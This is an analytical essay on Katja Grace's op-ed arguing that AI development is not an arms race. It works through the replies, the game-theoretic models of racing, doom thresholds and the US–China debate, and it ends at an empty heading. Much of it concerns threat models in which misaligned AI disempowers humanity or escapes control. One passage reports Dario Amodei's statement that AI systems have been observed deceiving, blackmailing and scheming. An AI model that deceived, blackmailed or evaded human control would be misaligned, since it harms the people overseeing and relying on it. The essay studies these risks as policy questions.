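# Katja Grace's "AI Is Not an Arms Race": the argument, the replies and the US–China debate

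## What the op-ed says and the argument it answers

Katja Grace's *AI Is Not an Arms Race* is a short opinion piece about the incentives of the companies and countries that develop artificial intelligence. Time published it on 31 May 2023, and an online bibliography lists the same text as *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*. Grace wrote it to answer a common argument for speed, that a careful developer who slows down just hands the lead to a careless one. She replies that the arms race comparison may get the incentives wrong, since the winner of a race to build advanced AI could be the AI itself.

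Grace runs AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. In a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she said the project breaks large questions, such as whether advanced AI will arrive abruptly, into smaller historical ones, such as whether Eli Whitney's cotton gin was a leap beyond earlier gins. AI Impacts was then part of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, though Grace called it "pretty separate". The project also runs a repeated survey of AI researchers, which provides the op-ed's main evidence. Grace's essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), published five months before the op-ed, sets out at length much of the reasoning that the op-ed covers in a sentence or two.

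### The argument for not slowing down

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote an influential version of the opposing argument in August 2022. His post, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released in audio, begins with an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental activists go to the same parties. Alexander observed that AI safety works like this, since two of the biggest teams trying to make AI safe were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest developers. He raised the possibility that people who fear AI should instead treat AI companies as Greenpeace treats Exxon, and press for regulation that slows them.

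Alexander then raised objections to that idea, which Grace summarised in her essay. The main one is that the safety community has most influence in the United States and over the companies most willing to listen, so a campaign for delay would mostly slow those. People elsewhere would go fast. Whether the world survived would depend on their competence, and what happened if it did would depend on their values. A worldwide agreement would avoid this, but coordinating the whole world is very hard, and some countries are "large, scary, and hard to talk to". Alexander's other objection was that campaigning against AI developers would betray allies whose goodwill helps to keep safety on the agenda inside the companies.

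The argument for racing can hold even if the careful side cannot build AI safely. Grace reported a version of it from conversations with friends. They said that if there is a slim chance of surviving even an AI that nobody has made safe, the other side will build one regardless, and your side would use control of the future a little better, then racing is worth it because so much depends on who wins if people survive.

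Each of these versions works only if the developers who hold back are mainly the careful ones, their rivals continue anyway, and it matters a good deal who finishes first. In the op-ed, Grace mostly disputes that it matters who finishes first, and she also questions whether rivals would continue anyway. She does not address the claim that mainly careful developers would hold back, which was central to Alexander's case.

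### Some terms from game theory

Both sides of this dispute rely on ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The simplest models of AI development have two players, and each can build a dangerous AI or pass (not build one). A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player. A choice is dominant if it is best for a player whatever the other does. A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither player would gain by changing only their own choice.

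The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. Police question two suspects separately and offer each a lighter sentence for informing on the other. Informing, or defecting, is dominant because it is better for each suspect whatever the other does. Both therefore inform, and both serve longer than if they had cooperated by keeping quiet. Grace treats an arms race as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each side arms, either to avoid defeat by an armed rival or to beat an unarmed one, so both pay for weapons and neither gains an advantage.

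A stag hunt resembles the prisoner's dilemma, but each player wants to cooperate if the other will. Two hunters can bring down a stag only if both hold their positions, while either can catch a hare alone. There are two equilibria, both hunting the stag and both chasing hares, and which one the hunters reach depends on whether they trust each other. A believable promise is therefore enough to secure cooperation, whereas in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma each side gains by breaking its promise. Grace's essay includes a simple model of AI development in which, at a middling risk of catastrophe, each player does best by matching the other, as in a stag hunt.

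AI researchers call a system misaligned if it pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not accept. Grace and Alexander both have in mind an outcome, often called doom, in which such a system kills or permanently disempowers everyone, including its builders.

### The evidence of danger

Grace begins the op-ed with experts' fears about AI. The day before it appeared, hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures had signed a one-sentence statement, published in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023): "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as AI professors from Chinese universities. Meta's leaders had not signed. The statement does not address how fast AI should be developed, so a signatory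 could still believe that their own company should build advanced AI first.

Grace also cites as evidence her summer 2022 survey of more than 550 AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Nearly half thought that, if people built it, there was at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the share as 48%. The op-ed does not mention that the median answer was 5%, or that a quarter of the respondents put the chance at zero.

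AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with a much larger group. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that 38% of 2,704 researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, ten percentage points fewer than the year before. The mean fell from 14% to 9% and the median stayed at 5%. Answers to more direct questions about human extinction or permanent disempowerment hardly changed between the two years, so concern did not clearly fall. Depending on the wording of those questions, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%. AI Impacts ran a further round in 2024, but at the end of October 2025 the *FAQ* on its methods still described the results as "coming soon".

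These figures are uncertain. Researchers asked about extinction through human inability to control AI gave a median of 10%, while those asked about extinction from AI advances of any kind gave 5%. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so a consistent person could not give it the higher probability. Different people answered the two questions, and the wording evidently shaped their answers. Only 15% of those contacted took part, but the result does not seem to come from worried researchers responding at a higher rate. AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had given the subject little or no thought, and their median was also 5%.

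The survey supports the claim that many researchers take the danger seriously, but it gives much less support to slowing down. Grace and colleagues asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, and about 35% chose slower than the current speed while 38% chose faster. They told respondents to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so fear of losing a race cannot explain the reluctance to slow down.

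The op-ed explains only briefly why advanced AI might be so dangerous. Grace writes that progress could produce artificial "people", smarter than any human, who have goals that conflict with humanity's and can act on them without help. They would be to us as we are to chimpanzees. She asserts and illustrates this rather than arguing for it, though she knew its weak points better than most, having published a long list of counterarguments. In the interview with Hear This Idea, she said she was most hopeful about the step from AI having goals to those goals being bad, and found it reasonably plausible that AI systems would end up "without terrible goals". Her case against racing requires only that the danger be real enough to matter, and the op-ed doesn't specify how large that is.

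### From the arms race to the thin ice

Grace next describes a textbook arms race, in which two sides buy weapons and neither gains an advantage, but neither can stop because the one that stops will lose. Her central objection is that a party in a classic arms race could always, in theory, get ahead and win, whereas in a race to build advanced AI, the winner may be the AI itself. She concludes that this "can make rushing the losing move".

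This is the most original step in the op-ed and the one Grace argues for, though very briefly, rather than simply states. In the race argument, whoever builds advanced AI first wins a prize. But if the first advanced AI is misaligned, the company or country that built it gets the same outcome as everybody else. Grace said in the interview that having nice people press the button does not help if nobody knows how to make the machine safe. Her hedges, "may" and "can", are necessary because if the chance of misalignment is very small, a large prize for coming first could still outweigh it, and the game would remain an arms race.

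The op-ed then lists five more factors that could change the game. It doesn't give evidence for them or say in which direction each would change the game, but the mechanisms are not hard to work out.

- How much safety does going slower buy? Delay is worth a great deal if researchers use the time to solve the problem. It is worth little if useful safety work is possible only once the dangerous systems are nearly built, a view that Grace's 2022 essay records among the objections to slowing down.
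- How far does one side's safety work protect everyone? A cautious laboratory whose methods its rivals adopt lowers the risk even when it loses. If the rivals ignore those methods, its caution buys much less.
- How bad is it to come second? For a company this might mean smaller profits. A government might fear domination by an enemy.
- How much does the danger rise when another party speeds up? Where one reckless developer is already enough to bring disaster, a second may add little. Where each adds to the risk, joining in is costly for the one who joins.
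- How do others respond? They might match a slowdown or exploit it.

Some of these can favour racing. A country that expects coming second to be catastrophic, and expects little benefit from delay, has a reason to hurry even if the op-ed's other points are right. The list is best read as what one would need to know before calling AI development a race.

Grace was bolder about the last factor in the interview, where she floated a "wild proposal" that the United States slow down a lot on its own and see how China reacts. She argued that such a sacrifice would show that American fears were sincere, and China might start to worry too. She offered this as something to explore and had no evidence that China would respond that way.

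Grace next claims that people can leave even a true arms race. They can talk, make commitments and check that others keep them, and lobby governments to regulate and reach agreements. She mostly asserts this in the op-ed and supports it in her 2022 essay, which lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution, including human cloning and the early genetic experiments that biologists suspended in the 1970s. She also points out that coordination doesn't require a treaty. For example, the whole world coordinates on not eating sand because almost nobody wants to eat it. If AI is that dangerous to whoever builds it, spreading good information could achieve much of this coordination. And if the United States would slow down were it not for China, then China is well placed to propose that both do so.

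The examples show that restraint is common, but they are a weaker guide to rivalry between great powers, because a country that forgoes human cloning does not expect its rivals to dominate it as a result. More than three years after the op-ed, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world still lacked the tools to pace progress deliberately. Like Grace, they proposed coordination as the remedy, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

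Grace writes that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, but could matter a lot to researchers and investors "chasing fame and fortune". She adds that talk of an arms race strengthens the story that they need to pursue those interests. When she says earlier that rushing can be the losing move, she means that it can be bad for the person who rushes, but here she allows that it may suit that person and harm everyone else. Both can be true, since a developer may care more about a shot at scientific success than about a danger that seems remote, as she had suggested in 2022. The difference affects the remedy, because persuading developers that they have misjudged their own interests won't help if they have judged them correctly, and they will need regulating instead.

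The op-ed closes by replacing the arms race with another analogy, in which a crowd stands on thin ice and everyone could reach riches on the far shore by stepping carefully. One person decides to sprint, reasoning that this might break the ice and drown everyone, but that Bob may be about to sprint anyway and would be clumsier. The careful AI laboratory reasons the same way, and the analogy makes that reasoning look foolish. Grace's conclusion is more guarded than either of the titles. She writes that we "could be in the exact opposite of a race", and that the best individual action "could be" to move slowly.

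The analogy assumes that walking is safer than running and that there are enough riches for everyone, which the arguments before it have not established. It also omits the case that most worries the people Grace is answering, in which the ice holds, Bob gets across first, and he keeps the others off the shore.

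## When racing is the losing move

The op-ed argues its case without numbers, but Grace's 2022 essay had supplied some, in three small games that show how the best choice changes as the danger grows. The games are about incentives, which can differ from behaviour. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, illustrates the difference with chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but any who want a prize are making a mistake. AI developers could likewise be going as fast as they can in a contest that speed does not win.

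### Three games

Each game has two players, who choose at the same time whether to build or pass. Each player has ten units to lose, and building lowers a player's payoff by one unit. In the arms race, a player who ends the round with more weapons takes everything the other has. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the player choosing the row.

| Arms race | Other passes | Other builds |
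|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **Build** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

Building is the dominant strategy. If the other player passes, building earns 9 instead of 0, and if the other player builds, it limits the loss to 1 instead of 10. Both players therefore build and each loses 1, though they would have lost nothing if both had passed. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

In the "suicide race", building costs the same, but if anyone builds, everyone loses everything.

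| Suicide race | Other passes | Other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | 0, 0 | −10, −11 |
| **Build** | −11, −10 | −11, −11 |

Here passing is the dominant strategy. If the other player builds, you are already doomed, and building too only leaves you worse off. Grace concludes that for anyone who thinks powerful misaligned AI means near-certain death, the fact that others are building AI is no reason to race.

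Grace acknowledges that few people are that pessimistic. In her last game, the "safety-or-suicide race", there is a 50% chance that anyone building AI destroys everything. If the players survive, the rules of the arms race apply. Each payoff is therefore halfway between those in the other two games.

| Safety-or-suicide race | Other passes | Other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
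| **Build** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Each player now does best by matching the other, as in a stag hunt. Neither gains by building alone, because an even chance of winning ten or losing ten averages out to zero, and building itself subtracts from that. But if the other side builds, building too is better than passing, because a builder who survives at least keeps what it has.

### How much danger it takes

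Grace works out only the 50% case. She observes that very low odds of destruction would return the game to an arms race and very high odds would return it to a suicide race, but she does not calculate the odds at which it changes. The thresholds below come from extending her game, not from her essay.

Let *p* be the probability of doom if anyone builds. A player who builds alone has an expected payoff of 9(1 − *p*) − 11*p*, or 9 − 20*p*. If neither player builds, each gets 0, so building alone is worthwhile only if *p* is below 45%. If the other player builds, the expected payoff is −1 − 10*p* for building and −10 for passing, so building is better as long as *p* is below 90%.

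| Probability of doom | Best reply to passing | Best reply to building | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 45% to 90% | Pass | Build | Stag hunt |
| Above 90% | Pass | Pass | Passing is dominant |

When the risk of doom, *p*, is between 45% and 90%, passing is best if the other player is at least 0.9/*p* − 1 likely to pass. That threshold is 80% at a 50% risk of doom, 50% at a 60% risk, and 20% at a 75% risk. At a 50% risk, a player who thinks the other is 70% likely to pass should therefore still build, even though building is as likely as not to destroy everything.

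This result looks bad for Grace's case partly because her numbers favor her opponents. She gives losing the race a payoff of −10, the same as extinction, so a player who passes while the other builds gets −10 whether or not extinction follows. Suppose instead that losing has a payoff of −2 and extinction stays at −10. Passing against a builder then has an expected payoff of −2 − 8*p*, and passing becomes dominant once the risk exceeds 50%. The 45% threshold doesn't change, because the payoff from losing doesn't affect whether to build when nobody else will.

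Her numbers also make extinction only ten times as bad as the expense of building the AI, which she says is unrealistic. If extinction counted as a loss of 100 units and losing the race still counted as a loss of 10, the prisoner's dilemma would end at a risk of about 8% instead of 45%, but passing would still not become the dominant strategy until the risk reached 90%. Making extinction worse allows mutual restraint at a lower risk, but it gives no one a new reason to hold back against a rival who is certain to build, whereas making defeat less bad does.

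The median researcher in Grace's surveys put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. At that probability, the game with her original payoffs is still an arms race, and the loss from extinction would have to reach about 170 units before mutual restraint became an equilibrium. Whether that is a large number depends on how one compares losing a contest with the end of humanity, which can't be determined from the games.

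### Safety work that helps the rival

Real developers can do more than build or pass, so the essay also includes a spreadsheet model in which two players, Alice and Bob, divide their effort between safety and capabilities. One of them is first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most or all of the mental work people do. Alice's chance of being first rises along an S-shaped curve as her capabilities effort increases relative to Bob's. Each player's total safety is their own safety effort plus a fraction of the other's. The possible outcomes range from utopia to doom and include "lock-in", in which the winner fixes poorly chosen values in place. In a second version, the amount of safety work is fixed in advance and the players choose only how fast to go.

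Grace gives an example chosen to sound like a case for racing:

- Unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and a further 7% chance of locking in something mediocre.
- Bob is putting everything into capabilities.
- Bob is also the worse steward. Even with an aligned AGI he has a 5% chance of a mediocre, slightly bad result, while Alice reliably gets the best one.
- Alice has a 50% chance of finishing first if she ignores safety, and no chance if she works on nothing else.
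- Half of Alice's safety work carries over to Bob.

Alice still does best to put everything into safety and let Bob win. A simplified calculation, which is not Grace's own, shows why. It assumes that getting Bob halfway to full safety gives his AGI an even chance of being aligned. If Alice races, she and Bob each win half the time, both with an unaligned AGI. If she works only on safety, Bob always wins, and his AGI is aligned half the time. So in half the cases, she exchanges her own victory with an unaligned AGI for Bob's victory with an aligned one. If utopia counts as 1 and doom as 0, and unaligned AGI turns out as well as utopia when it causes neither doom nor lock-in, her victory with an unaligned AGI is worth about 0.86 and Bob's with an aligned one about 0.95.

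The result therefore depends heavily on Bob's values. If Alice expected to live under his domination and rated his aligned AGI below 0.86, she should race. It also depends on Bob using her safety research while he races at full speed. Without that spillover, working only on safety would achieve nothing, because Alice would never finish first. The model also assumes that enough effort will make AGI safe, which may be false if nobody knows how to align it.

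Grace's essay includes the objections about spillover and values, which her friends raised. She says the models "probably aren't very good", but are better than the intuitive ones that support racing. She claims only that the best speed is hard to guess and sensitive to many plausible assumptions, and the example supports this.

### Models in which somebody always builds

An early formal model of an AI race gives a bleaker picture, largely because it has no option to pass. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI, each choosing only how careful to be. A team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, which runs from 0 to 1, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams all have the same level of "enmity"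 towards one another, which is 0 if they do not mind who succeeds and 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Cutting a corner makes a team slightly more likely to win and to cause a disaster if it wins. In equilibrium these effects balance. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if that is negative. Here *n* is the number of teams, *e* is their enmity and *μ* is the importance of skill relative to risk-taking. If *μ* is 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the probability is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity in the two-team case reduces it to zero.

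Knowing more about capabilities makes disaster more likely. For the same two hostile teams, the formulas give a two-thirds chance of disaster whether each team knows only its own capability or both capabilities are public. When both are public, the leading team can be only as cautious as its lead allows, and the lead may be small.

Armstrong and colleagues explain how careful rivals will be once they have decided to build. Their model can't show whether building is wise because it has no outcome in which nobody builds. At full enmity, losing is as bad as doom, as in Grace's games. In their model, a team's caution protects the world only if that team wins, so there is no equivalent of the spillover that decides Alice's choice.

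*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, also assumes that somebody builds AGI. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first, while a country that stays at baseline against an accelerating rival has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both countries’ payoffs fall by *c* to reflect the added risk of catastrophe.

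Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this is more than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, there are two equilibria, as in a stag hunt, and both countries prefer the one at the baseline pace. With invented numbers, if coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2 and *x* is 25%, the advantage is worth 2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is below 2 and a stag hunt if it is above 2. The finding is therefore more conditional than the report's title.

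In this model, accelerating is always the best response to a rival who accelerates, because the country bears the cost *c* either way. That assumes a second racer adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations, and Grace's three games also make it. Suppose instead that each builder in Grace's game brings a separate 20% risk of doom, and that losing has a payoff of −2. Building alone then has a payoff of 5, but joining another builder has a payoff of −4.6, compared with −3.6 for passing. Each player wants to build only if the other doesn't, so the game becomes chicken. One of the five factors in the op-ed was how much the danger rises when another party speeds up.

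The RAND report also includes a repeated version of the game, in which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives and earn returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. If steady development brings higher interim returns than accelerating alone, cooperation can survive even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. These returns matter more when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, so they would support cooperation less if both countries came to think AGI was close.

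### What victory is worth

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are much more hopeful. They call the situation a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. They accept the premises of the case for racing, which are that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything) would give a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put survival first. But they argue that these premises also make racing extremely dangerous. A nuclear power about to lose its deterrent might attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat any army would be ruinous if its makers lost control of it, and a race would leave them less time to learn how to control it. Even if they did control it, the few people in command of it could overthrow their own government.

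In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if its rival is just 11% likely to do the same, compared with 80% in Grace's game at even odds of doom. The threshold is this low mostly because mutual restraint is worth 10 and racing alone only 2. A government with more faith in its engineers would value winning alone much more highly, and Katzke and Futerman do not derive the 2 from their three dangers.

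They concede that a state concerned only with survival might knowingly risk doom. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as doom, they will build. Fear of attack does not necessarily lead to restraint either. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the two countries in which cooperation brings the most growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

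*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, treats the value of winning as a variable and calculates the risk of doom, *p*, at which the game changes. Let *W* be the value of winning with an aligned AI and *D*, a negative number, the value of doom. If nobody builds, everyone gets zero. A sole builder expects (1 − *p*)*W* + *pD*, which falls below zero once *p* exceeds *W*/(*W* + |*D*|). Above that point, mutual restraint is an equilibrium and the game is a stag hunt. The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. Grace's 45% fits the same formula, because her sole builder stands to gain 9 or lose 11.

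The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, an opponent of AI pauses, who argued that deterrence cannot work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, he wrote, but on the view of people worried about AI safety, building AGI and firing it are the same act. By the formula, the 50% figure holds only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than victory is good. Ash's worry about a secret project is harder to dismiss, because at the threshold, restraint is worthwhile only for a player who is certain that the other will hold back. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good, a 20% risk of doom lowers the required confidence to 44%.

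A reader of the post also objected that a leader who expects advanced AI to stop ageing may see winning as the difference between dying and living more or less forever. That would raise *W*, and therefore the threshold.

In the cases so far, a lone builder has always won. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a state that could break an agreement and still lose. If victory is worth at most 1.5 times what the state would have under the agreement, and the risk of doom is at least 10%, breaking it is worthwhile only for a state that puts its odds of winning at about 3 to 1 or better. That matches a simple calculation that counts defeat and doom as zero, 1/(0.9 × 1.5), or 74%. The threshold depends heavily on the value of victory. States that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their amount might value victory at anywhere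 from 2 to 10 times what they would have under the agreement, and at 5 times the same calculation gives only 22%.

Rivals may also be unequal. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give racing a 15% risk of catastrophe and let one country start ahead. If the two countries are evenly matched and fully hostile, and there is little uncertainty about the technology, a mutual pause is stable in their model once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. In the LessWrong formula, the threshold at the same risk is 5.7 times. The thresholds differ partly because a country that pauses in Roussel and colleagues' model can still finish first, safely, so it gives up less. But when one country has a clear lead, the leader may prefer to pause while the laggard races, seeing a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion".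 Trust would not prevent it, because the laggard prefers to race even if it is sure that the leader will pause.

### When the rival is already racing

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of even an enormous catastrophe would not deter anyone from deploying AGI. Two players each decide whether to deploy first or come second. If the AGI is misaligned, both suffer the same loss whoever deploys it, so the loss cancels out when a player compares the two options, leaving only the prize and the cost of building. Players may then deploy even when they expect to end up worse off than if nobody had. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region", which grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

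The same effect appears in Grace's numbers. At a 50% risk, joining another builder has a payoff of −6, which is still better than −10, and making extinction ten times worse did not change the 90% threshold. The disagreement is over whether the rival might still hold back. Tan compares only leading with following, so he leaves out the outcome in which nobody deploys. He defends this on the grounds that his players are already in a race, whereas those in the RAND model choose before it starts. If he is right about the real situation, the players have already missed the equilibrium of mutual restraint that Katzke and Futerman recommend.

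Tan also finds that players who trust their own safety work more than their rival's have an extra reason to hurry, and that this "saviour premium" increases with the size of the catastrophe. Among such players, those most afraid of catastrophe may therefore race hardest.

The cancellation holds only if one player's choice affects neither when the rival deploys nor the rival's chance of disaster. That is false in Grace's spreadsheet, because half of Alice's safety work reaches Bob. It may be false in Tan's setting too. He assumes that alignment becomes more likely the longer research continues, so if one player's restraint led the other to wait even a little, the risk would fall for both.

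## The case for racing and the answers to it

Few advocates of racing answered Grace's op-ed by name. They made their case in their own essays. Mateusz, who analysed the argument for racing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, says it became prominent only in 2024. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) find four assumptions behind the argument: AGI is feasible soon; controlling it first would bring a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world; a country's safety depends on who gets that advantage; and some rival is racing for it or soon will be. Many advocates accept all four and also accept that AGI is dangerous, so they still need a reason to think the winner would control the AGI it had built.

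### If doom is unlikely

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, thought there was nothing to control. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World* came out on 6 June 2023, six days after the op-ed. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023) quotes the essay's claim that AI "doesn't have goals" and will no more come alive than a toaster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote his view that the real danger was "that China wins global AI dominance" and the West does not. The essay ended "We win, they lose". *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’* (Guzman, 2023) reported that he wanted companies to be free to build as fast and aggressively as they liked.

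Grace could agree that racing makes sense if the risk of doom is low enough, since her own games turn back into an arms race in that case. But Andreessen gives a poor reason for thinking the risk is low. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist whose research group works on AI safety, points out in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that someone fleeing a heat-seeking missile does not care whether it is conscious or has goals in any human sense. He also quotes Andreessen calling AI "gloriously, inherently uncontrollable", which is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster.

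Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favours an American lead but rejects the same reasoning. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he considers the argument that people need not fear AI going rogue any more than they fear a robot vacuum cleaner doing so. He answers that developers have already seen AI systems deceive, blackmail and scheme, and that training them is more like growing something than building it.

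### How bad a Chinese victory would be

Someone who puts the risk of doom at 5% or 10% still has to weigh it against the harm of losing the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gives the fullest account of that harm in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might turn against them. With superintelligence, a dictator could replace them with robots that obeyed one person, and use AI systems to check every citizen for dissent. Dictatorship has never been permanent, but this might make it so. Aschenbrenner says he does not know what China's leaders intend, but he cites the detention of a million Uyghurs and the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms as reasons not to trust them.

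In 2024, a pseudonymous writer tried to weigh this danger against the risk of extinction using a Monte Carlo model, which draws each uncertain quantity at random many times and averages the results. On the model's scale, extinction is 0 and advanced AI built by an international consortium under no time pressure is 1.

| Outcome | Risk of doom | Value if no doom | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
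| US wins a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| China wins a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| China builds, no race | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Joint project | 2% | 1 | 0.98 |

The writer expected racing to be worse than letting China build alone, but it scored slightly higher, at 0.754 against 0.722. Attempting a joint project, with China building alone if the attempt failed, scored 0.748 assuming a 10% chance of success and 0.774 assuming a 20% chance.

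These results are so close that small changes could reverse them. By a simple calculation from the averages (not the writer's own), trying for a joint project scores the same as racing if it has about a 13% chance of success. Racing also scores lower than standing aside if the risk of doom after an American victory is about 16% instead of 10%. The writer chose 10% to suit a typical reader, but personally put the risk at about 60%, mostly from races, and at 45% without a race. With those figures, racing would score about 0.35 and standing aside 0.47.

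A reader objected that, in the model, China is certain to build first if the United States does not race. A slower America might still win, and China might slow down too. If America finished first a quarter of the time without racing, at the same 10% risk of doom, the two policies would be about equal. Another weakness of the model makes racing look worse than it should. The model gives the United States a head start of only a year and makes the arrival dates so uncertain that, judging from the averages, America wins only about 53% of races. If it won 80% of them, racing would score 0.81, and a joint project would need a 35% chance of success to match it.

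The value of a Chinese victory matters more than any of these adjustments. The writer set it high, reasoning that any government would probably waste most of humanity's long-term potential, that American officials in control of such a system might start to ignore their own voters, and that ordinary life in China did not seem very bad. Aschenbrenner would reject the figure. If a Chinese victory were worth half as much and the other risks were unchanged, racing would be better than standing aside unless the risk of doom after an American victory reached about 58%. If a Chinese victory were as bad as extinction, racing would be better at any risk short of certainty. People who agree about the danger of misaligned AI can therefore still disagree about whether to race.

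### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner also worries about losing control of superintelligence, and he thinks this strengthens the case for staying ahead. He expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one. During it, he writes, the leading country may need to stop for six months, or to move much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe. A country with a two-year lead could "cash in" part of that lead to do so, while one with a two-month lead would have to press on. This is the careful developer's argument that Alexander described in 2022, applied to countries.

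A safety treaty seems "fanciful" to Aschenbrenner. He argues that governments that took AI seriously enough to negotiate would also see that falling a few months behind might leave them behind for good. Each would therefore have a strong motive to cheat and would expect the other to cheat first. He contrasts this with late Cold War arms control, which was stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a secret crash programme would have gained little.

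Amodei proposed a similar plan in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in a passage that Tegmark quotes at length. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chains, develop AI quickly and deny its adversaries advanced chips. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported its effort to promote democracy. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than competing.

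Both plans rely on the first country's lead over the second, but the total time before AGI matters too. Suppose a country brings AGI forward by two years to arrive a year before its rival. Even if it spends the whole lead on caution, safety researchers will have had a year less than without the race. That could still be better for safety if research on nearly finished systems is much more productive than research today. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report this as a common argument for racing, because stronger systems are more relevant to study and may be able to do safety research themselves. The leader must also choose to stop. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be militarily decisive, which would tempt a government to use its lead before it shrank.

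Tegmark has a more basic objection. He expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it, so he calls the coalition strategy a "suicide race" in which both sides lose if either finishes. He argues that most alignment work has trained models not to say bad things, but hasn't changed their goals. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI, and says a company with such a plan would have no reason to keep it secret, since it would want AGI to be controlled even if a rival built it first.

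Tegmark wants countries to race instead to develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals. Each government would ban AGI until its makers could give numerical safety guarantees, like those regulators require for jet engines and nuclear reactors. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest and could then press other countries to follow. The two governments therefore wouldn't need to trust each other at the outset, but the Chinese government would need to believe that AGI would be uncontrollable. If it thought the risk of losing control was 10%, it might see an American ban as an opportunity.

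Amodei disagrees with Tegmark's estimate. In his 2026 essay he calls misalignment a real risk and thinks the world is considerably closer to danger than it was in 2023, but he denies that misalignment is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles". He has seen many neat theories about AI behaviour fail, so he distrusts one that predicts certain disaster. A reader of Tegmark's essay suggested that the central disagreement was about whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than more or less permanent authoritarian rule.

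### What the winner does next

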